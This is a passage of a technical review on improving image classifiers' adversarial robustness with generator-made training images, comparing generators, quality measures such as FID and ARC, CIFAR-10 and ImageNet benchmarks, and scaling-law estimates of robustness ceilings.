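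StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but training with its images gave robust accuracy 2.56 points lower. Its images raised clean accuracy the most, by up to 3.45 points, compared with up to 2.05 for DDPM and up to 1.27 for BigGAN. VDVAE images didn't raise it. The images that most help a network recognise ordinary photographs are therefore not necessarily the ones that most help it resist attacks.

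Any flaw in the baseline would shift all five gains equally, so it would not change the ranking. However, the ranking is based on one reported network per setting, which matters for the three weakest generators but makes little difference for the two strongest.

### Neighbours in feature space

FID can miss what matters here because it compares only two summaries of the images. It passes real and generated images through the Inception network, computes the mean m and covariance C of the resulting features for each set, and takes

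$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A generator that had memorised its training set would reproduce both summaries almost exactly and score close to zero. But it would be useless for adversarial training, since the classifier already has those images.

Gowal and colleagues therefore looked at individual images, using the same nearest-neighbour test as for the Gaussian samples. They reduced each image's Inception features to 100 numbers before measuring distances. They assessed complementarity by how the nearest neighbours split between training images, test images and other samples. Ideally, each group would account for a third.

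Coverage is the share of test images that are the nearest test image to at least one sample, however far away that sample is. The standard for comparison is 10,000 real training photographs, which cover 52.27% of the test set because some test images are nearest to several photographs and many are nearest to none.

| Images | Nearest neighbour in training set | In test set | Among the other samples | Test images matched |
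|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect generator | 33% | 33% | 33% | About 52% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% |
| MixUp | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% |

DDPM comes closest to the ideal. Its samples lie near training and test images equally often, which suggests that it doesn't copy training images, and they match almost as many test images as real photographs do. BigGAN doesn't seem to copy either, but 70% of its samples are closest to another BigGAN sample. They are either unlike photographs or too similar to each other, and BigGAN's low coverage fits both explanations.

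MixUp images stay near their originals but still match 45.61% of the test set, close to DDPM's figure, because the coverage measure ignores distance. MixUp would therefore rank far above BigGAN on coverage alone.

Ranking the five generators by the share of neighbours among their own samples gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy. FID differs only in placing StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM, and these two are about three points apart on the neighbour measure. A difference on one pair is weak evidence that the neighbour measure predicts robust accuracy better than FID does.

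Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 memorised its training set slightly. Their evidence is that 10,000 samples had 91 more training neighbours than test neighbours, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second feature space, the same comparison showed a larger imbalance for DDPM, 31.20% to 26.39%, but they report no StyleGAN2 figures for that space.

The test is also less sensitive to copying than they assume. They write that a generator that had memorised its training set would find all its neighbours among the training images. But the comparison includes only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so four out of five copies would have no original to match. By a rough calculation, 42% of a pure copier's neighbours would be training images, 22% test images and 36% its own samples. MixUp reaches 90% training images almost certainly because its blended images were made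 from the same 10,000 images used as the reference.

### Training on generated images alone

Setting α to zero trains the robust classifier only on generated images and their pseudo-labels, which makes differences between generators easier to see. With a million DDPM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, about four points more than with the 50,000 original images alone. It reached 43.34% with BigGAN images.

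Gowal and colleagues also tested each network on 10,000 new images from the generator used in its training. The network trained on DDPM images scored 5.74 points higher on these images than on photographs, and the one trained on BigGAN images, which are far easier to classify, scored 51.61 points higher. Drawing more samples generally improved accuracy with both generators, but it couldn't add the kinds of images that BigGAN never produces.

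Sehwag and colleagues independently found the same advantage for DDPM. They trained the smaller ResNet-18 and got 53.1% with a million DDPM images, 48.7% with the original training set, and 45.0% with a million StyleGAN images. None of the other five generators they tested did better than StyleGAN.

Since DDPM learned only from the original photographs, its advantage over them suggests that adversarial training wastes some of the information they contain.

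### How much of each batch to generate

The best mixing factor depends on the generator. It was 0.8 for the Gaussian fit, so generated images made up a fifth of each batch. Sehwag and colleagues tried ten values with DDPM images and found that 0.4 worked best. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used the newer diffusion model EDM and chose 0.3 for a million generated images and 0.2 for more.

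This pattern fits Xing and colleagues' formula, in which the best share of generated data is 1/(1 + n₁b²/v₁), where b is the generator's bias and n₁ and v₁ are the number and variance of the real images. The best share of 20% for the Gaussian images implies that n₁b²/v₁ is 4, and EDM's 70% implies about 0.43, so by this estimate the Gaussian images have roughly three times the bias of EDM's. The formula also implies that generated images used alone should beat the originals used alone exactly when their best share is above one half. DDPM fits, since its best share was 60% in Sehwag and colleagues' search and its images alone gave better results than the originals. BigGAN images alone did worse than the originals, so their best share should be below one half.

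Generated images should also help less when the real dataset is larger. Gowal and colleagues set α to 0.8 for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, even though they used a strong diffusion model.

Tuning the mixing factor α for one generator can bias a comparison with others. Sehwag and colleagues tuned α with DDPM images and used 0.4 for every generator. Ten million StyleGAN images then lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 52.5%, while DDPM images raised it to 60.6%. Gowal and colleagues tuned α for each generator and gained 3.73 points with StyleGAN2. The fixed α could explain much of this disagreement, although the networks and numbers of images also differed.

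The large lead of diffusion models over GANs may also be specific to CIFAR-10. On CelebA, a dataset of faces that Sehwag and colleagues sorted into four classes, DDPM beat a GAN by only 0.3 points, 63.4% to 63.1%, and both improved on the baseline of 60.2%. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, the difference was 0.2 points, but neither generator improved on the baseline by more than 0.3.

### A score based on perturbed images

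Sehwag and colleagues looked for a way to predict how useful a generator would be before training a robust classifier on its images. They used a discrimination test in place of the conditional Wasserstein distance.

An ordinary discriminator can't predict which generators will help, because it can identify nearly every generated image by small flaws. A ResNet-18 could tell real images from generated ones with at least 98.3% accuracy for all seven generators, including DDPM. Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker perturb every image by up to ε before the discriminator classifies it. The perturbation hides small flaws, so the discriminator has to rely on larger differences. Those should be the differences that matter to a robust classifier, since it learns to ignore small changes.

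Let R(ε) be the accuracy of the best possible discriminator under perturbations of size ε. Guessing gives one half. The score, which they call ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and that level:

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(R(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

A small ARC means that accuracy falls to guessing after very small perturbations. The score has a simple link to the Wasserstein distance. Pair every real image with a generated one of the same class, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If two paired images are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no discriminator can tell them apart. The discriminator can therefore do better than guessing only on the remaining pairs, which gives

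$$R(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac12\,P(\text{distance}>2\varepsilon)$$

Integrating both sides over ε shows that ARC is at most a quarter of the Wasserstein distance.

To estimate the score, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 discriminator for each generator at several perturbation sizes and measured the area under the resulting curve. They then compared the score with the robust accuracy of classifiers trained only on each generator's images.

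| Generator | Source of labels | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Classifier | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | Classifier | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | Generator | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

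ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID is wrong by 1.7 places on average. FID's largest error is on WGAN-ALP, which has the worst FID of the seven but leads to 43.5% robust accuracy, 11 points more than DiffBigGAN, whose FID is much better. Computing FID with a network trained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet doesn't solve the problem. The average pixel distance from a generated image to the nearest real one does slightly worse than FID.

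ARC also differs by a factor of five between DDPM and StyleGAN, whereas the neighbour measures barely distinguish DDPM from StyleGAN2. But ARC predicts the order of the generators much better than the size of the differences in robust accuracy. From StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, the score more than triples and robust accuracy falls by 1.5 points, while from E2GAN to DiffCrBigGAN, the score rises by a tenth and accuracy falls by 5.9 points.

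The labels may explain some of the ranking. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce images without a class, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled them with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 test photographs. The other four generators take a class as input, and that class became the label even if the image showed something else. In ordinary training, the three sets with classifier labels gave the highest clean accuracy, between 92.3% and 94.8%, while the other four gave 84.9% to 91.2%. Labelling all seven sets with the same classifier would show how much of the difference comes from the images. ARC does not use labels, so its perfect ranking would be partly luck if labels mattered a lot.

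The ARC ranking is also for training on generated images alone. Sehwag and colleagues didn't compute ARC for Gaussian samples. Their score would presumably be very poor, but that wouldn't rule out a small gain when most of each batch is real.

### Sampling steps and class labels

Wang and colleagues used EDM, a diffusion model that needs only about 20 steps per image and has a better FID than DDPM, although people can't see the difference between the two models' images. They changed mainly the images and kept the training procedure close to the earlier one. With a million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. Gowal and colleagues had reached 60.73% with a million DDPM images.

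Better pictures explain only part of the 2.62-point difference. EDM received the class as an input, while DDPM's images had pseudo-labels. Without class inputs, EDM's images gave 62.45%. Wang and colleagues also used label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the labelled class to the others and added 0.52 points in their tests. Gowal and colleagues don't list it in their training setup. If these effects add up, the change from DDPM to EDM would account for about 1.2 points.

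A cleaner test of image quality varies only the number of sampling steps in EDM and keeps the number of images fixed. Too few steps leave the images unfinished.

| Sampling steps | FID, class given | Robust accuracy, class given | FID, no class | Robust accuracy, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% | 1.963 | 62.45% |
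| 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% | 2.011 | 62.24% |

In both versions, 20 steps gave the best FID and the best robust accuracy, and more steps made both slightly worse. The change from 5 to 10 steps is far larger than the variation between runs, but the differences beyond 15 steps are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. The accuracies at 5 steps are a little suspect, because Wang and colleagues report lower accuracies there under PGD, which should be the weaker attack.

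Within one generator, a better FID goes with more robustness, but FID is a poor guide for comparing different generators, even when their scores are almost equal. VDVAE's FID was 36.88 before filtering, and that of five-step EDM without class inputs was 37.78. For each, the researchers generated five million images, labeled them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth. Compared with training without generated data, VDVAE's images raised robustness by 1.07 points and EDM's by 2.82.

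Another limit of FID is that it doesn't measure whether images are labeled correctly. EDM images generated in 10 steps with a given class have a worse FID than those generated in 20 steps without one (2.477 against 1.963), but training on them led to higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%) and raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points. This is probably because their labels are better. The classifier that assigned the pseudo-labels is 96.15% accurate on test photographs, so it mislabels some images.

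This seems to contradict the seven-generator comparison, where the sets with classifier labels did well. The difference may come from how reliably each generator produces the class it is given. If EDM nearly always generates a horse when given the label "horse", that label is better than a classifier's guess. For a weaker GAN, the classifier may be more reliable.

### Choosing and steering samples

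If some generated images help more than others, a trainer could generate extra images and discard the least helpful. Sehwag and colleagues used their robust discriminators to score six million DDPM images by how recognisably synthetic each remained under a perturbation of 0.25/255. They ranked the images by score, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. The least recognisably synthetic group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than the most recognisably synthetic.

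The practical gain was much smaller. Out of 15 million images they kept the best ten million and compared them with ten million random ones:

| Network | Norm | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞ | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 77.8% |

Removing the worst third changes the average image only a little, and most DDPM images were useful to begin with. Selection also takes a lot of computation. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four graphics cards to generate a million CIFAR-10 images, so generating the five million they discarded would take about five days at that rate. They also removed images on which two classifiers disagreed and both were less than 90% confident, which added 0.1 points.

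Selecting generated images by a classifier's confidence, as Carmon and colleagues did with web images, can make the dataset worse. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, keeping the fifth with the highest confidence improved VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78. Selection helps VDVAE by removing its many poor images, but BigGAN's images are already easy to classify, so keeping the easiest probably reduces their variety further.

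Wang and colleagues applied the same filter to their sets of one million images but not to larger ones. Training on one million images filtered from five million gave 63.35%, while training equally long on five million unfiltered images gave 64.05%. They changed α slightly between the two runs and didn't compare one million filtered images with one million unfiltered ones. Still, someone who has already generated five million images seems better off using them all.

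Steering the generator avoids producing unwanted images in the first place. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) do this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*. At each denoising step they add the gradient of a contrastive loss, which pushes the samples to be easier to tell apart. They argue from a theoretical analysis that distinguishable samples are critical for robustness. This agrees with the repaired version of Proposition 2, which requires generated images with different labels to lie more than 2ε apart. BigGAN shows the risk of going too far, since its images are very easy to tell apart but don't prepare a network for photographs.

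### Whether image quality explains the gain

Wang and colleagues conclude that bringing generated data closer to the real distribution makes classifiers more robust. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also treat data quality as a basic variable, alongside network size and dataset size. To separate the effect of image quality from the effect of the number of images, they built CIFAR-10 training sets with seven different FIDs, from 35.54 down to 1.65, and let each network see every image only once.

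Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the most important factor. They noticed that classifiers trained with generated data need fewer internal dimensions to keep their accuracy, and they connect this with an earlier observation that diffusion images are easier to classify than photographs. They suggest that generated images might help partly because they are simpler than real ones, but they leave this idea for future work and report no experiment that tests it.

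Simplicity can't be enough, because BigGAN's images were by far the easiest to classify robustly but helped much less than DDPM's. It may still help if the images are also varied. DDPM images are somewhat easier than photographs, by 5.74 points for a network trained on them, and they cover most of the real distribution. A large supply of varied but fairly typical examples could be easier to learn from than 50,000 photographs that include many odd ones.

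Wang and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation, that EDM's images improve the network because some are hard to classify robustly. They point out that accuracy on the training data falls as they add generated images. But accuracy would also fall if the added images were easy, because a network can memorise 50,000 images but not several million.

"Quality" also covers how realistic single images are, how much they vary and whether their labels are right, which FID combines or leaves out. The sampling-step experiment changes realism and probably variety at the same time, so it can't show which one matters. One could separate them by training on equally large sets of 20-step EDM images, some drawn from the whole distribution and others from only part of each class. The images would be equally realistic, so any loss of robustness would come from the missing variety.

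## Benchmarks: generated data against extra real data, and the effect of scale

In 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 network used half a million photographs from outside the training set. By 2023, a network of the same size scored almost five points higher with generated images and no outside photographs. The comparison is uneven because the newer network also had a better training procedure and a hundred times as many extra images.

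### CIFAR-10 results from 2020 to 2026

The table lists results against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, all measured with AutoAttack or an equally strong set of attacks. An epoch here means 50,000 images drawn from the mixture of original and extra data, so 2,000 epochs is 100 million images. The leaderboard listings don't give the training length for the two networks trained with outside photographs.

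Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the diffusion recipe to a Vision Transformer with 2×2-pixel patches in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The table gives their result as Huang and colleagues report it.

| Work | Network | Extra data | Extra images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | None | 0 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
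| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Photographs | 500,000 | – | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best RobustBench entry with outside data, early 2023 | WRN-70-16 | Photographs | – | – | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 1 million | 400 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
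| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | EDM | 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | Three diffusion-type generators | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-B/2 | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | ViT-B/2 | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

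The largest runs of 2021 and 2023 allow a fairly clean comparison between generators. Both used a WRN-70-16 and drew 100 million images in total. Robust accuracy was about 4.6 points higher in the 2023 run, although it used only half as many distinct images, generated with EDM instead of DDPM. Label smoothing and better class labels probably account for some of the gain, as they did in the smaller runs.

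Beyond a certain number, extra distinct images seem to matter less than longer training. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 1,600 epochs with 50 million EDM images and got 67.17%. The same network reached 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs.

Generated data can also make a small network more robust than a much larger one trained without extra data. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million DDPM images reached 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with 50.64% without them. The much larger WRN-70-16 reached 57.14% without extra data.

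Since 2023, most of the progress has come from the network and the training procedure. Peng and colleagues redesigned the residual network and reached 71.07% with 50 million generated images. Wu and colleagues' transformer gained slightly more. Huang and colleagues then added 0.72 points by aligning the transformer's internal features with those of the diffusion model. Their comparison leaves out the 73.71% result from 2024, which is still the highest in the table. When it appeared, it was almost three points above the best RobustBench entry.

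### Whether the gap has closed

In 2021, generated data matched photographs on robust accuracy, but it took 200 times as many images. Training on 100 million DDPM images gave 66.10%, compared with 65.87% for half a million photographs. That difference is 23 test images, well within the variation between training runs. Clean accuracy was still 2.36 points lower with the generated images. With a million DDPM images, the WRN-70-16 gained 6.44 points of robust accuracy, about three quarters of the 8.73 points that photographs had added.

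The smaller WRN-28-10 shows the same pattern. In 2021, RobustBench listed two such networks trained with extra photographs, at 60.04% and 59.64% robust accuracy. A third, trained with a million DDPM images instead, reached 60.73%, but it classified only 85.97% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 88.25% and 89.36% for the two trained with photographs.

Training with EDM images removed the deficit in clean accuracy. With a million of them, the WRN-70-16 reached 91.98% clean and 65.54% robust accuracy, both close to the results of the 2020 network trained with extra photographs. With five million, its robust accuracy was clearly higher than that network's. This comparison overstates the value of generated images because training methods had also improved by 2023. Without adjusting for that, one photograph is as useful as two to ten EDM images.

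A fair test would train the same network with the same procedure on CIFAR-10 alone, with added photographs, with added generated images, and with both. None of the headline results comes from such a test. Between 2020 and early 2023, the best result with photographs rose by 0.71 points, while the best result without them rose by 13.55. Much of this difference reflects where researchers put their effort after 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn. A network trained with those photographs and the latest procedure would almost certainly beat 66.58%.

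The theory also suggests that outside photographs and generated images would work better together. The photographs would add new information, and the generated images could still help the network use the larger training set efficiently, though that benefit would probably shrink as the number of photographs grew.

In another respect, the comparison favours photographs, because the extra ones came from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Even so, adding a second half million photographs brought no improvement in 2020. A generator, by contrast, can keep producing images of the right classes for as long as there is computing power to run it.

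SVHN would be a good dataset for a fair comparison of generated and extra real data, because it comes with 531,000 additional labelled digits from the same source. Researchers have already used these digits to study unlabelled data. Training one model on them and another on an equal number of generated digits, using the same method, would separate the benefit of new photographs from that of a better training method.

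Generated images can replace the originals in a classifier's training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier on 300 million generated images, showing it each image once and none of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Real photographs influenced it only through the image generators. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, both higher than Wang and colleagues' best network.

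### A formula for the effect of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this progress could continue. They varied the quality of the generated images across seven levels, the number of images from 5 million to 100 million, and the size of the network, using eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They used 238 training runs to estimate how the loss depends on each factor.

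Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID of the generated images. With the fitted constants, and after some simplification, their main formula is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set. The first term is the loss due to the network's finite size, the second is the loss due to the finite number of images, and the third is the loss that remains however large both become. A higher FID increases the third term and reduces the gain from additional images.

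To turn the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their trained networks:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

AutoAttack figures are usually about one point lower. For a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million EDM images with an FID of 1.82, the three terms of the loss are 0.064, 0.107 and 0.567. The last term is the floor, and it makes up more than three quarters of the loss. The next table puts other values into the formula to show how much each kind of improvement would help.

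| Training | Loss | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 100 million EDM images | 0.737 | 70.5% |
| Same images, unlimited network size | 0.674 | 75.3% |
| Same network, unlimited EDM images | 0.630 | 78.5% |
| Same network, 100 million perfect images (FID of 0) | 0.687 | 74.3% |
| Unlimited network size and unlimited EDM images | 0.567 | 83.3% |
| Unlimited network size and unlimited perfect images | 0.480 | 89.8% |

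The last row is the paper's reported ceiling of about 90%, which requires a perfect generator. With EDM images, the same formula levels off at about 83%, so better generators would still help even with unlimited computation.

### The cost of further gains

One step of adversarial training with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about three for a normal training step. The attack accounts for 20 of the 27, because each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the image. One more pass computes the prediction on the unperturbed image, and the loss and weight update take the remaining six.

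For the wide residual networks in the study, the total number of arithmetic operations is close to

$$C\approx 7822\,N D$$

The formula counts only the classifier's training, not the generation of images. It gives about 2×10¹⁹ operations for the 2020 network without extra data, 2×10²⁰ for Wang and colleagues' best network and 1.4×10²¹ for the network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is three points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' network, but training it took about seven times as much computation.

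Further gains soon require much more computation because the exponents in the loss formula are small. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both multiplies the computation by more than 350 without lowering the loss floor.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people on this test, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. They conclude that progress depends more on better training algorithms and architectures than on larger training runs.

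The formula did help them allocate computation better. It recommends increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be roughly three times as large. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of data it used. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, reached 71.59% with the same computation by training on more images. If the classifier will be used often, it can be worth choosing a network even smaller than the formula recommends. The formula predicts that a network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

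Generating the images could take much longer than training on them. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues needed six hours on 32 TPU cores to train a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs, so 2,000 epochs would take about 30 hours. At the speed that Sehwag and colleagues reported for DDPM, generating 100 million images would take about 99 days on four graphics cards, though EDM needs far fewer steps per image.

Huang and colleagues report that each CIFAR epoch takes about two minutes on four H100 GPUs, so a 2,000-epoch run takes nearly three days. Their whole project, including preliminary work and ImageNet, used an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

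### How reliable the ceiling is

Within the tested range, the formula predicts results well. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs with their best generator, then fitted the effect of image quality to three other sets of images. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings they had left out of the fit.

The formula also agrees reasonably well with the headline results. With one percentage point subtracted because AutoAttack is a stronger attack, it predicts 67.6% for the 2021 network trained with 100 million DDPM images, which scored 66.10%. It predicts 69.5% for Wang and colleagues' best network, which scored 70.69%, and about 72.5% for the record network, which scored 73.71%. The last two may have scored higher than predicted because their training data included original photographs, while the formula is based on runs that used only generated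 images. The DDPM network may have scored lower because its labels came from a classifier and it was trained without label smoothing.

The ceiling is much less certain, because it lies 16 points above the best network in the table. One source of error is the conversion from loss to accuracy. A straight line fits the trained networks closely, but it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere before that. If it bends between current networks and the loss floor, the ceiling could be several points away from 90%.

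The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. The simple formula above fits poorly when the data include the worst images, which have an FID of 35.54. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted a more complicated one in which the benefit of extra data runs out sooner when the images are poor. Its floor for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87% on the same line. Both fits leave out small networks trained on very large sets of good images, because those networks did worse than the formulas could account for.

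The results since 2024 don't test the ceiling, because Wu and colleagues' 71.31% and Huang and colleagues' 72.03% are compatible with any ceiling above the current record. They do show that the compute estimate depends on the method. Huang and colleagues' feature alignment gained 0.72 points for about 4% more training time, while a wide residual network of the kind in the formula would need roughly 60% more computation for the same gain.

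### Attacked images that people misclassify

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer show the object in their label. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their record network misclassified. Three members of the research group classified these images and then the unperturbed versions, rating their confidence as low or high each time. The general-purpose model GPT-4 classified only the attacked versions.

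People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unperturbed versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If people classified the other 7,371 test images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, which is close to the ceiling from the formula.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants (one of them GPT-4) chose the correct label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise, but in 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one perturbed horse looks like a dog.

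Some perturbations within the 8/255 limit change what people see in an image, although the limit is based on the assumption that none of them change the true label. A network can't be expected to call a picture a horse when people see a dog. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Most of the network's mistakes are still on images that people can recognise.

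The study is too small to set a precise limit, with only three participants, all from the research group. The images were also hard to classify even without the attack. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people classified only about 89% of the unperturbed versions correctly, so nearly a third of their errors on attacked images would have occurred anyway. But the attack was designed to mislead the network, not people, and one aimed at people would presumably lower their accuracy further.

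The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Earlier work on larger images found that perturbations mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust. A weaker network would fail on many images whose perturbations look like noise to a person. Both 90.46% and the formula's 89.8% depend on rough assumptions, so their close match may be partly a coincidence.

Invalid images may affect training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks halfway between a horse and a dog after the ordinary ten-step training attack, but the classifier must still learn to label it "horse". They suggest filtering out such images during training, but did not test whether this helps.

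### CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet

Generated data also improves robustness on other small-image datasets, and under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10. The next table combines results from Gowal and colleagues, who used DDPM, and Wang and colleagues, who used EDM. The networks are WRN-70-16 for the two CIFAR datasets and WRN-28-10 for the others. Perturbations are limited to 128/255 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞.

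| Dataset and norm | No extra data | Best with outside photographs, early 2023 | 1 million DDPM images | 1 million EDM images | 50 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 74.50% | 82.32% | 78.31% | 81.16% | 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 30.03% | 36.88% | 33.49% | 38.69% | 42.67% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 56.83% | – | 60.90% | 61.85% | 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞, generator fitted to TinyImageNet | 21.56% | – | – | 23.40% | – |
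| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞, generator fitted to ImageNet | 21.56% | – | 26.66% | 31.30% | – |

On CIFAR-100, DDPM images gave half the gain from outside photographs, while a million EDM images gave a larger gain than the photographs. Labels may explain part of the difference between DDPM and EDM. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the ordinary classifier that labelled the DDPM images was right on 79.98% of test photographs, whereas the EDM images needed no pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, where pseudo-labels were much more accurate, switching to EDM helped less.

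With 50 million EDM images, the CIFAR-100 network also reached 75.22% clean accuracy, compared with 60.86% without extra data. This is a much larger improvement than on CIFAR-10. Generated images seem to help more when a dataset has few photographs per class.

On TinyImageNet, generated images helped much more when the generator had trained on additional photographs. Wang and colleagues generated a million images for the dataset's 200 classes with each of two EDM models. Images from the model trained on TinyImageNet alone raised robust accuracy by 1.84 points, and images from the model trained on ImageNet raised it by 9.74. Both classifiers trained for 400 epochs with the same batch size, but original images made up 40% of each batch in the first case and 20% in the second.

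The ImageNet generator was trained on about two and a half times as many photographs of the 200 classes, and on photographs of 800 other classes. Most of the 9.74-point gain therefore depended on outside photographs, although they influenced the classifier only through generated images. Some of TinyImageNet's test pictures may also have been in the generator's training data, which would inflate the measured gain.

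### ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test of generated data because it already has over a million training photographs. The table shows robust accuracy at the usual limit of 4/255, with and without generated images. The first three comparisons come from Gowal and colleagues and the last two from Huang and colleagues, who generated images with LightningDiT, a diffusion model from 2025.

| Network | Starting weights | Epochs | Generated images | Without them | With them | Gain |
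|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 200 | 5 million, DDPM | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 100 | 5 million, DDPM | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 200 | 5 million, DDPM | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXt-B | DINOv3 | 100 | 4 million, LightningDiT | 49.40% | 54.34% | 4.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 | 100 | 4 million, LightningDiT | 51.62% | 54.88% | 3.26 |

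In 2021, the gain from generated images depended on how long the network trained. They improved the ResNet-152 by 2.27 points after 100 epochs, but by less than a point after 200. Doubling the training time without generated images added 4.40 points, more than the images added at either length. A short training run can therefore make generated data look more useful than it would be in a longer one.

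Gowal and colleagues attribute the ResNet-50's negligible gain to its limited capacity, in line with their theory that smaller networks tolerate imperfect images less well. Another possible explanation is that a small network already trained on more than a million photographs has little left to gain from extra data of any kind. On CIFAR-10, where photographs are scarce, even the small ResNet-18 gained nearly eight points from generated images.

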